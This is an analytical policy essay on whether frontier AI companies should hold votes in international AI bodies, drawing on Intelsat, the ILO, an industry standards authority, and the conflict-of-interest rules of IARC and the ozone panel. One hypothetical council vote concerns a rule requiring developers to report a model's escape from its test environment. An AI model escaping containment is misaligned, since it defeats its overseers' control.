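A company with a vote could help decide what an international body does, which no adviser, observer or employee on loan can do. None of the intergovernmental AI bodies created since 2023 appears to give companies votes, but two older organisations show how it could work. Private companies voted in Intelsat, a business they had helped pay for, which ran the first global satellite network. Employers' representatives still vote in the International Labour Organization (ILO), which writes rules that employers may later have to follow.

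### How companies voted in Intelsat

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and manage a network of communications satellites. Governments signed a treaty, and a second agreement, later called the operating agreement, covered the network's finances and operation. A government could sign the second agreement itself or choose a telecoms organisation to sign, invest and vote in its place. This organisation was a state post office in many countries and a private company in a few.

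The United States chose the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company that Congress had created for the purpose in 1962. Telecoms companies owned half its shares and the public owned the other half, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Each group had six of the 15 directors, and the US president appointed the other three.

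In Intelsat, a signatory's votes matched its share of the investment, which depended on how much its country used the network. Intelsat at first estimated use from international phone traffic. The United States, which made the most calls, started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5% however many countries joined later.

COMSAT could therefore block any decision alone, but it needed another 12.5% of the votes to pass fourteen kinds of important decision. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% if members still disagreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans couldn't block a launch indefinitely if those three sided with the United States. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

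COMSAT managed the network and also cast the largest vote on how to run it. Other countries accepted this only for a time. New agreements took effect in 1973, capping the US share at 40% and moving management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. They also created an assembly in which each member state had one vote, alongside a board of governors whose membership depended on investment. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

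COMSAT's large vote is weak evidence that Google or OpenAI should get one. The US government designed COMSAT, partly to stop the phone company AT&T from building a monopoly network that would have served mainly rich countries. Governments did not create today's frontier AI companies and have no right to appoint directors to their boards.

### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought, a research organisation, suggests Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work. The United States would keep most of the control through weighted votes, but important decisions would also need other members' votes, which would give US allies some influence. A few countries could sign a temporary agreement first and negotiate a permanent one later. Intelsat's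 members signed their temporary agreement within two years of the American law that created COMSAT.

The proposal leaves the voting shares and how to calculate them to future work. It discusses votes mainly as something states would hold. It argues that Intelsat is a promising design if governments want an international AGI project, but not that such a project is a good idea.

Companies could fit into this design in at least two ways. The United States could create an AI version of COMSAT and let OpenAI, Anthropic and Google own part of it, as telecoms companies owned part of COMSAT. Or the project could hire them as contractors. Intelsat's managers used competitive contracts to develop its technology, so a firm could build a satellite without having any say in the organisation. The choice would affect safety as well as profits, because a part-owner could vote on which tests a new model must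 pass, while a contractor would have to run the tests it was given.

How votes are calculated would matter just as much. Suppose a project costs $100 billion, of which governments pay $70 billion and three companies pay $10 billion each. If votes are proportional to investment, the companies hold 30%. If decisions need a two-thirds majority, the companies could block one with the help of any government that had paid $4 billion. Their share of the votes might be even larger if it were based on computing power, because private firms own almost all the specialised chips.

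Forethought recognises that governments were much more involved in satellites than they have been in AI. The US government developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled every American rocket that could launch a satellite. Forethought doesn't think this difference undermines the model, although it expects governments would have to hire expertise quickly. The difference probably matters more than Forethought suggests, because controlling the rockets let the US government set COMSAT's terms. If a government instead needed an AI company's engineers, models and data centres, it would have to bargain for them, and the company might ask for votes in return.

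A companion piece, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, includes draft treaty text based heavily on Intelsat. It favours a project with a legal or practical monopoly on developing AGI. The companies would then have to join the project, work for it or give up their main goal. It would be hard to get them to cooperate without offering them something, and any vote they received would be worth far more than if the project had competitors.

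### Employers at the International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency founded in 1919, sets international standards on matters such as working hours, child labour and safety at work. Each member state sends four voting delegates to the ILO's yearly conference: two for the government, one for the country's employers and one for its workers. Delegates vote individually, so an employers' delegate can vote against their own government.

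The government appoints the employers' delegate but has to agree on the choice with the country's most representative employers' organisation. Companies therefore vote only through these organisations. Toyota, for example, has no seat, though it can try to influence whoever represents Japanese employers.

A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. Employers hold a quarter of the votes, so they can't block a convention alone if every delegate votes. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, which then apply it through their own laws, so employers who lose the vote in Geneva can still lobby against ratification at home.

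Employers have nevertheless blocked ILO action when they lacked the votes to defeat a proposal. In 2005 delegates voted 288 to 8 for a convention on work in the fishing industry, but it failed because so many employers abstained that the total was one vote short of the quorum. Delegates adopted a revised version two years later. The committee that examines countries' failures to keep their commitments needs employers and workers to agree on a list of cases. In 2012 the two groups couldn't agree on a list because they disputed whether an ILO convention protects the right to strike, so the committee examined no cases that year.

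Workers have as many votes as employers in the International Labour Organization, which makes it easier to defend giving employers a vote. An AI body would have trouble finding a similar group to balance the votes of AI companies. The people with an interest in how companies build AI include its users, workers who might lose their jobs to it and people who have never used it. Campaign groups could hold seats on their behalf, but few have anything like a trade union's membership, and the groups often want different things.

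### Four seats or ten

Suppose an international AI council has 40 seats, like the council of states in the Oxford proposal, but gives some of them to companies. Decisions need the support of two-thirds of the members, so it takes 27 votes to pass one and 14 to block it. The table assumes that everyone votes and that the companies vote together.

| Company seats | Allies the companies need to block | Other members needed to pass a decision the companies support | Other members needed to pass a decision the companies oppose |
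|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 10 | 23 of 36 (64%) | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| **10** | 4 | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| **14** | None | 13 of 26 (50%) | Impossible |

Ten seats would give companies the same share as employers have at the ILO. The council might, for example, vote on a rule requiring developers to report within three days any model's escape from its test environment. If the ten companies opposed the rule, four governments could defeat it by joining them. Those might be the four governments that most want the companies' data centres.

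Absences would help the companies if the rule counted only the votes cast. If ten governments were absent, 30 members would vote, and a decision would need 20 votes to pass and 11 to block it. Ten companies would then need one ally to block it instead of four. A large AI company can afford to send someone to every meeting, but many small countries can't.

The number of seats matters much less if governments and companies must approve a decision separately, because the companies can then block it alone. Suppose the council has 36 governments and only four companies, and a decision needs two-thirds of the votes in each group. Three of the four companies would have to agree, so two could block a rule that the other two and all 36 governments supported.

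These figures overstate the companies' power in one respect, because competitors won't always vote together. A company that already reports every escape might be happy to make its rivals do the same. As with the footnotes in the Oxford proposal, companies would mostly unite against burdens they share, and those are also the issues where an independent decision matters most.

### The case for and against a vote

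The strongest argument for giving companies votes is that they may contribute money. Intelsat's members put up the capital and shared the returns, so it was reasonable for the largest investors to have the most say. Similarly, a company that helped pay for an international computing centre could fairly expect a vote on its budget. This argument applies to shared projects but not to an inspection agency, because a company that helped fund the agency could use its vote, or a threat to withdraw its money, to get gentler inspections.

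Supporters could also argue that offering companies votes would help an AI body get information from them. Intelsat gave members free access to its inventions and technical data. An AI body could instead require information from its members, letting companies keep their votes only while they handed over test results from unreleased models. Without that condition, a company could vote on a rule about dangerous models without describing its own. Such an exchange makes more sense for the UN than for the EU, whose AI Office can already demand information.

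The argument that voting would commit companies to the rules is weaker. A company that helped to write a rule and voted for it would find it awkward to break the rule later, and its engineers might have made the rule more practical. But companies will readily vote for rules that place little burden on them. A company that loses an important vote can leave a voluntary body, and governments may weaken a rule in advance to prevent this.

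The main argument against giving companies votes is that they would be voting on their own duties. Recusal can keep a company out of decisions about itself, but it doesn't work for a rule that covers every frontier developer. If all the affected companies recuse themselves, they have no vote on the rules that matter most to them, and if they all stay, the industry helps decide how strictly it is regulated.

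Votes could also let the largest companies help pass rules that burden smaller ones. A testing requirement that costs $20 million per model would be trivial for Google but might ruin a start-up without a seat.

A body could let companies vote on projects they help fund and leave safety rules to governments. The main difficulty would be deciding what counts as a safety rule. For example, a vote to cut the inspectors' travel budget is formally about money, but it could protect a company from scrutiny more than a change to the rules would.

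### China's new organisation and the proposed UN fund

China announced plans for a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July.

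The ministry describes the organisation as "independent" and "intergovernmental", and its founding members are all countries. The ministry's announcement mentions no seats, votes or observer status for companies. The organisation's rules could still let companies attend meetings, advise it or pay for projects, as many intergovernmental bodies do.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan with 14 other international AI arrangements shortly before the signing. They scored the organisation one out of five on whether it had a charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and defined membership. Under the plan, any sovereign state could join, regardless of its political values, but it was still unclear who would pay and who would decide. The founding agreement may have settled some of this, but neither announcement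 describes a voting rule.

Chinese companies may not need seats to influence the organisation. China proposed and hosts it, so developers such as Alibaba could take their concerns to their own government, much as OpenAI could in a US-led body.

A seat for corporate donors is more plausible at the global fund for AI that the UN's Advisory Body recommended in 2024. The fund would help poorer countries get computing power, data and AI models. It would accept money and in-kind contributions from public and private sources, so a cloud company could donate computing time. An independent governance structure would manage the fund, but that leaves open whether donors would have seats or votes.

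The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is one model for giving companies a vote. Its board has 20 votes, ten for donors and ten for recipient countries and civil society groups. Private companies share one of the donor votes, and private foundations share another. A decision needs two-thirds of each group, or seven of its ten votes, so the companies' representative can block a decision only if three other donor votes also go against it. An AI fund with the same structure would give Microsoft, Google and all other corporate donors one vote to share.

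Even one seat would need a conflict-of-interest rule. If the fund were buying computing services for African universities, the corporate donors' representative might well work for one of the bidders.

### The companies' own standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned their own standards body. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. The model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need top engineers and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

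Hassabis originally wanted the US government to oversee his proposed system for reviewing AI models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that companies would at first submit models voluntarily, and that passing review could later become a condition of selling them. Altman's proposed forum would instead be international and would certify countries as well as companies.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of an AI safety standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three had been talking since before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate their testing and auditing. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they had decided to go ahead without government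 oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies had given up on federal oversight, at least for the time being, after a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Their planned body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. How it would enforce any of this was undecided.

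The companies have not announced who would govern it. Stan reports that the working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive, but does not say how many board seats the companies or anyone else would have. In an analysis of self-regulation for frontier AI, Lawfare says the make-up of the board may be the most important design choice, because it could determine whether the industry captures the rules.

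FINRA's board must have more members representing the public than the industry, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Public members can still develop conflicts of interest, which can shift the board's priorities. The council also compares industry funding to banks and companies paying agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis, a practice that badly damaged trust in the ratings.

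A more basic difference from the planned authority is that FINRA has legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, the features that Lawfare says separate such bodies from voluntary self-regulation. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA, reviews its rules and keeps authority over important decisions, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out. Brokers can't leave just because they dislike a rule. The plan reported in September had no government oversight, and the companies can't give themselves legal authority or force a competitor to join.

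It would therefore share FINRA's main weakness, which is that firms help write the rules they must follow, but it would have no equivalent of the federal agency that can correct FINRA's rules. It could still be useful, because a common format for incident reports would make companies easier to compare, and certified auditors would probably be better than auditors each company chose by its own criteria.

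Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs safeguards but objects to a few companies deciding who writes them. Cohere competes with all three companies, so he has an interest in the outcome too. His complaint is still fair if smaller developers would have to meet standards without a vote on them.

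On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business signed a voluntary accord on self-regulation, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Each company promised to have strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

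Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump expected the companies to be "policing each other". But the steps in the accord mostly have each company policing itself, with an auditor's help. A joint authority that certified the auditors would fit the accord well and give the companies some collective control over who checked them.

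The three companies do not appear to have launched the authority or named its board by early December. They may still intend to, since OpenAI promised in late November to work with its competitors on voluntary standards.

The authority would be an industry body with no treaty and no member states, but it could still affect international rules. If it already had testing standards, it would be an obvious choice for the American industry body in OpenAI's proposed coalition. Other governments in the coalition might then start from standards that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had written, even if no company had a vote in the coalition.

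## How other technical bodies have used industry experts

Bodies that assess chemicals and medicines have worked with company experts for decades, under the kinds of rules that AI bodies are only starting to write. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of WHO, lets scientists with a conflict of interest speak at its meetings but doesn't let them help draw its conclusions. The technology panel of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gives industry engineers full membership. Both bodies have had to tighten their rules.

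### What IARC's invited specialists may do

IARC's *Monographs* review whether something people are exposed to, such as a pesticide, can cause cancer. A working group of scientists drafts each review over several months, then meets for eight days in Lyon, France, to settle the text and a classification. If the scientists can't agree on the classification, the majority decides.

Working group members must have no conflict of interest. That became harder to arrange as companies paid for more of the research, because a scientist who knew a chemical well might have taken money from its maker. IARC created the role of "invited specialist" for such people, as Cogliano, Baan and colleagues explain in *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* (2004). The table compares it with the two nearest roles:

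| Task | Working group member | Invited specialist | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Draft the section on human exposure** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Review other people's drafts** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Speak in discussions** | Yes | Yes | Only if the chair allows it |
| **Draft text on the cancer data** | Yes | No | No |
| **Chair the meeting or a subgroup** | Yes | No | No |
| **Take part in the evaluation, by consensus or vote** | Yes | No | No |

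Specialists serve as individuals, while IARC assumes that observers serve their sponsoring organisations. IARC publishes the relevant interests of both. IARC's *Preliminary Short List of Participants* (2024) gives nearly the same limits for specialists as those in place 20 years earlier.

The section on exposure covers what a substance is used for, how much of it companies make and how people come into contact with it. A company chemist may know these facts better than anyone, and they don't determine whether the substance causes cancer. An AI body could divide its text similarly, letting an engineer from OpenAI describe how companies train and release models but not judge how dangerous the models are. Separating the two would be harder in AI, since describing a company's safeguards already gives readers an idea of how far to trust them.

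IARC also tries to avoid needing specialists. Cogliano explains in *Protecting the Scientific Integrity of the IARC Monographs* that when an expert has a conflict of interest, IARC first looks for a comparable expert without one. It invites the conflicted expert as a specialist only if that person's knowledge is unique. At the meeting, the experts also complete the conflict-of-interest form of *The Lancet Oncology*, a medical journal. The journal's editor reviews the forms independently and publishes any conflicts beside a summary of the results.

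Cogliano, who used to work at IARC, also lists ways interested parties have tried to get round the rules. They have disguised fees as travel expenses and produced last-minute reanalyses to counter unfavourable studies. They have also sent staff to Lyon to follow a meeting from outside the room, communicating through an observer or an invited specialist. A ban on drafting does not stop a specialist from passing on what members say.

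### The dispute over glyphosate

In March 2015 an IARC working group classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's product Roundup, as probably carcinogenic to humans. Christopher Portier, a biostatistician, attended as an invited specialist. His conflict of interest came from a part-time job with a campaign group, the Environmental Defense Fund, rather than from ties to a company. IARC disclosed this job two months before the evaluation.

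Critics later alleged a second conflict. One was Lamar Smith, then chair of the US House science committee, whom Domel quotes in an article for the Texas Farm Bureau, a farmers' organisation. Smith alleged that Portier had admitted under oath to working with a law firm for months before he took on the IARC role. He wrote that the same firm hired Portier as a litigation consultant within nine days of IARC's announcement. The firm later sued Monsanto on behalf of people who blamed Roundup for their illnesses.

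Corporate Europe Observatory (2017), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, disputes this. It found that Portier received a draft contract on 29 March, 19 days after the meeting ended, and signed it in early April. Portier told the group that he had made a mistake in his testimony and had no earlier contract with the firm. The group saw the glyphosate contract, which makes the dates it reports more credible, but it acknowledges that Portier had helped with its own research. It agrees with the critics that he should have disclosed the contract that November, when he coordinated an open letter about glyphosate to the EU's health commissioner.

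There is fairly good evidence that the limits on Portier's role held. In a briefing for its governing councils, IARC (2018) reported that neither the 16 working group members nor Monsanto's observer had complained of undue influence by him. Four days after the working group met, the observer told Monsanto that the meeting had followed IARC's guidelines, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

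It is much harder to tell whether Portier changed anyone's mind. In a letter to the House committee, IARC (2018) confirmed that he had full access to the drafts and spoke at the meeting. IARC keeps drafts confidential to protect its scientists from pressure and doesn't attribute changes to individual members. Outsiders therefore had to rely on participants' accounts, which did little to convince people who already distrusted IARC.

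The dispute also drew attention to how experts can earn money after a meeting from their inside knowledge of an evaluation, even if they had no say in the result. In 2015 the law firm paid Portier for a few hours' advice on a type of cancer and on how IARC works. By June 2017 he had billed about $160,000, according to Monsanto's lawyers, mostly for preparing to testify as an expert witness.

In 2019 IARC adopted a stricter rule for working group members. They must refrain from consulting, expert testimony and other paid activities on the topic until IARC publishes the final *Monograph*, according to IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019). Samet, Chiu and colleagues (2019) write in *The IARC Monographs* that the rule is meant to stop members from using their participation for later financial gain. But the rule seems to leave out invited specialists,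 so it wouldn't have applied to Portier. An AI body that copied the rule should extend it to everyone who reads the drafts.

### Engineers with full seats

The people who set up the Montreal Protocol's technology panel in late 1988 soon decided that most of the expertise they needed was in private companies. They arranged the panel's work so that company experts could easily take part, according to *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* in Issues in Science and Technology. The panel's successor, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), still advises governments on which ozone-depleting chemicals industry can replace and what replacing them would cost.

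The answers often depended on details of manufacturing. Electronics companies used solvents containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to clean residue off circuit boards after soldering, then discovered that they could make the boards without cleaning them. The IPCC's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer* cites this as a redesign that also brought unexpected gains in productivity. Soon after governments signed the treaty, large electronics firms formed a cooperative, one of several arrangements that helped new methods spread.

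An atmospheric scientist could not have told governments that the cleaning step was unnecessary. This is a good reason to have engineers on the panel, but it doesn't show how much the panel achieved. The treaty had already given companies a strong reason to look for substitutes, and they might have found many without the panel.

Governments aim for about half of TEAP's members to come from developing countries, but its rules set no minimum or maximum share for company employees. Industry members are hard to count because some are consultants with several clients. In the declarations that UNEP, the UN's environment programme, publishes online, one co-chair describes herself as an independent consultant who often works for the agencies that carry out the treaty. Companies still employ some members, as a disclaimer in the panel's latest progress report shows (TEAP, 2026).

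The arrangement probably worked better for ozone than it would for AI, because the companies had conflicting interests. Chemical firms sold CFCs, while electronics firms bought them and could save money by replacing them. If an engineer from a chemical firm exaggerated the difficulty of replacing a solvent, an engineer from an electronics firm could contradict them. TEAP also has a narrower task than most AI bodies, since it presents technical and economic information and doesn't recommend policy.

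### How the ozone panel's rules became stricter

Conflicts of interest were more troublesome when countries asked for exemptions. Farmers used methyl bromide, for instance, to kill pests in soil, and a government could request an exemption if growers had no workable alternative. One of TEAP's committees assessed these requests, and any member with ties to growers or to a company selling a substitute had a stake in the outcome.

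Governments rewrote part of the panel's code of conduct in 2006 (UNEP's *Decision XVIII/19*) and adopted much fuller rules in 2012 (UNEP's *Decision XXIV/8*). The exemptions probably added to the pressure for change, although the 2012 decision doesn't mention a particular dispute. It refers to the conflict-of-interest procedures of two other environmental bodies and stresses that members should avoid even the appearance of a conflict.

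The 2012 rules are far more detailed than anything the UN has published for its AI Panel:

- **Disclosure.** Members declare their interests every year, including who pays for their work on the panel, and report any important change within 30 days.
- **Secrets.** A member can refuse to disclose an interest that would reveal confidential commercial information. The member must then declare the refusal and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics.
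- **Recusal.** A member with a conflict can be barred from the decision only, or from the discussion as well. Even a fully recused member may answer questions if the panel asks.
- **Advice.** Three senior government representatives advise on difficult cases.

A recused member who only answers questions has a smaller role than an IARC specialist, who can also join the discussion. A member barred only from the decision has much the same role as the specialist. So the two bodies use experts with conflicts of interest in similar ways, although they started from opposite principles.

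Recusal is hard to impose on TEAP's own members. If the panel and the member can't settle the matter by discussion, three-quarters of the other members must vote to exclude the member from a piece of work. On a panel of 20, that means 15 of the remaining 19, so five of them could block it. This threshold protects an unpopular expert from a hostile majority. In an AI body of the same size with the same rule, it would also protect an AI company's employee if five other members came from the industry and took the employee's side.

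The rules cover only current interests, so a pending job application counts as a conflict, but the possibility of a future one doesn't. A government scientist who hopes to join Anthropic next year would not have to declare that until they apply.

### Who gets to see the declarations

Most scientific bodies ask experts to declare their interests, but they differ in who can read the answers. Tucker and colleagues compare the first three bodies in the table:

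| Body | Who sees an expert's declaration |
|---|---|
| **European Medicines Agency** | Anyone, through a searchable database of individual forms |
| **WHO** | WHO staff see the form; the public sees relevant interests before meetings and in reports |
| **IPCC** | A standing committee, in confidence |
| **TEAP** | Anyone, because members' declarations are online |

A public database and a committee work well together as safeguards. The database lets journalists find ties that officials missed or ignored, while the committee can remove people from a discussion, though outsiders have to trust its judgement. The UN's AI Panel has so far published neither its members' declarations nor a procedure for reviewing them.

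Some experts might refuse to serve if a body published all their interests, including their shareholdings. WHO reduces that problem by publishing only the interests relevant to the meeting. On an AI panel, though, almost any tie to a frontier AI company would be relevant, so this approach would give a member from Google little privacy.

Cogliano warns against declaration forms that ask experts to speculate about whether a government decision might affect their funding. IARC instead asks for facts, such as any income or research support from companies whose products expose people to the chemical under review. This matters because people are poor judges of their own bias. One expert explained a missing declaration by saying that the money didn't affect their views. An AI body could ask experts whether they hold shares in named developers or have received consulting fees or free computing time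 from them, and let someone else judge whether these ties could bias them.

### Practice inspections at chemical plants

Companies can also help design a procedure without judging anyone. In the late 1980s, governments negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention ran practice inspections to test their draft rules. Some took place at commercial plants whose owners had agreed to host them. The plants made ordinary products, but inspectors would need to check such sites because similar equipment can often make chemical weapons.

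A practice visit let both sides see how long an inspection took, which records were useful and where an inspector might come across a trade secret. Confidentiality was a serious concern for the industry, and the final treaty has detailed rules on it. During a short-notice "challenge" inspection, for example, a site can cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers. The government concerned must then try to answer the inspectors' questions in another way.

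Frontier AI companies could host similar trials with an older model, whose theft would do less damage. Inspectors might learn whether they could test the model's hacking ability without copying it, and how many failed attempts they would need to see before concluding that it lacked that ability. However, some of the chemical treaty's protections wouldn't transfer. Inspectors can examine a reactor vessel while the computers are off, but they can't test an AI model that way because it runs on the computers.

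### Does company money change conclusions?

Medicine has the best numbers on industry influence. A 2012 systematic review by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 48 studies that each compared company-funded research on drugs or medical devices with other research. Company-funded studies were 1.32 times as likely to report a favourable result (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*. If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a treatment, about 66 of every 100 company-funded ones would.

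Company-funded studies were also less likely to find harms, as *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* points out. Cochrane's 2017 update covered 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials. Its results were similar to those of earlier reviews, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

The company-funded trials did not score worse on standard measures of quality, such as the risk of bias, which may be the most useful finding for AI bodies. Their conclusions may have gone beyond what the data supported. A reviewer who checked only whether a company's method was sound could miss that.

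The review shows an association, but company money may not have caused all of it, because companies might choose to fund trials of treatments that are more likely to work. The pattern also varies by field. Of 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery, five found a significant link with favourable results and six didn't.

Small samples make some of the negative results hard to interpret. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link in 67 trials of ingredients added to infant formula. But 32 of the 40 company-funded trials (80%) reached a positive conclusion, compared with seven of the 11 trials known to have other funding (64%). The ratio of these two rates, about 1.26, is close to Cochrane's. With only 11 trials in the second group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

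Sharing the cost with other funders may reduce the effect. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 trials with company funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding. They also favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials with a company employee among the authors and 79% of those without. Companies may put their own staff on the trials they expect to succeed, so this difference doesn't prove that the employees changed the results.

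This evidence is about who funds and conducts research. It doesn't measure the effect of having a company employee on a panel that reviews other people's research, so it is more relevant to how an AI body uses developers' test scores than to how it chooses its members. A developer can run a test many times, with different instructions and tools, and publish the best score. The medical figures are a good reason to look for an independent result before relying on that score, but a panel can't use them to work out how much to subtract from it.

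### Few companies, secret results and fast releases

IARC's rule depends on having other experts to choose from. If one toxicologist has taken money from a pesticide maker, another who hasn't may know the chemical nearly as well. But almost everyone with direct knowledge of an unreleased AI model works for its developer, and most of the rest are testers the developer chose. An AI body that looked for a "comparable expert" would often end up with an employee of a competitor. Invited specialists would then be common rather than exceptional, and the body would need to limit how many could attend at once.

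The ozone panel's mix of interests would be hard to reproduce with only a handful of frontier AI companies, but their business customers could add some of that variety. Mozilla, for example, had its own count of the flaws it fixed in Firefox while using Anthropic's model. A bank or hospital that had tried several companies' models could challenge a developer's claims from experience, as electronics firms could with CFCs. But these customers would know little about unreleased models, and some might depend on a developer for essential services.

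Secret data is a more difficult problem. IARC considers only public evidence. Since 2019, companies have been able to have unpublished studies considered if they make them public through a regulator before a deadline. They must also give enough detail for the working group to judge whether they picked favourable results from a larger set. An AI body could adopt nearly the same condition by requiring developers to publish every test they ran on a given ability and the number of attempts.

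IARC's rule would slow warnings. Under it, a panel would have had to wait six weeks for Anthropic's results on Claude Mythos Preview. The ozone panel's rule on secrets wouldn't prevent this delay either. It deals fairly with members who can't disclose an interest by keeping them out of the topic, but the other members still don't learn the secret. If several companies were working on similar unreleased models, the ozone panel's rule could exclude all their employees from the chapter where governments most wanted their help.

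How fast a body works affects its conflict-of-interest rules as well as its science. The IPCC takes six to seven years over each assessment cycle, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. IARC posts the names of likely working group members about two months before a meeting so that outsiders can report undeclared ties. The UN's AI Panel can publish a brief within weeks of an incident, which would not leave time to vet members the way IARC does.

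TEAP's standing declarations suit that pace better, because the panel already knows its members' interests when a question comes up. But a member could leave a university for Google and work on a brief about Google's models before the 30-day deadline for reporting the change. An AI body would do better to ask members to confirm their declarations before starting each brief.
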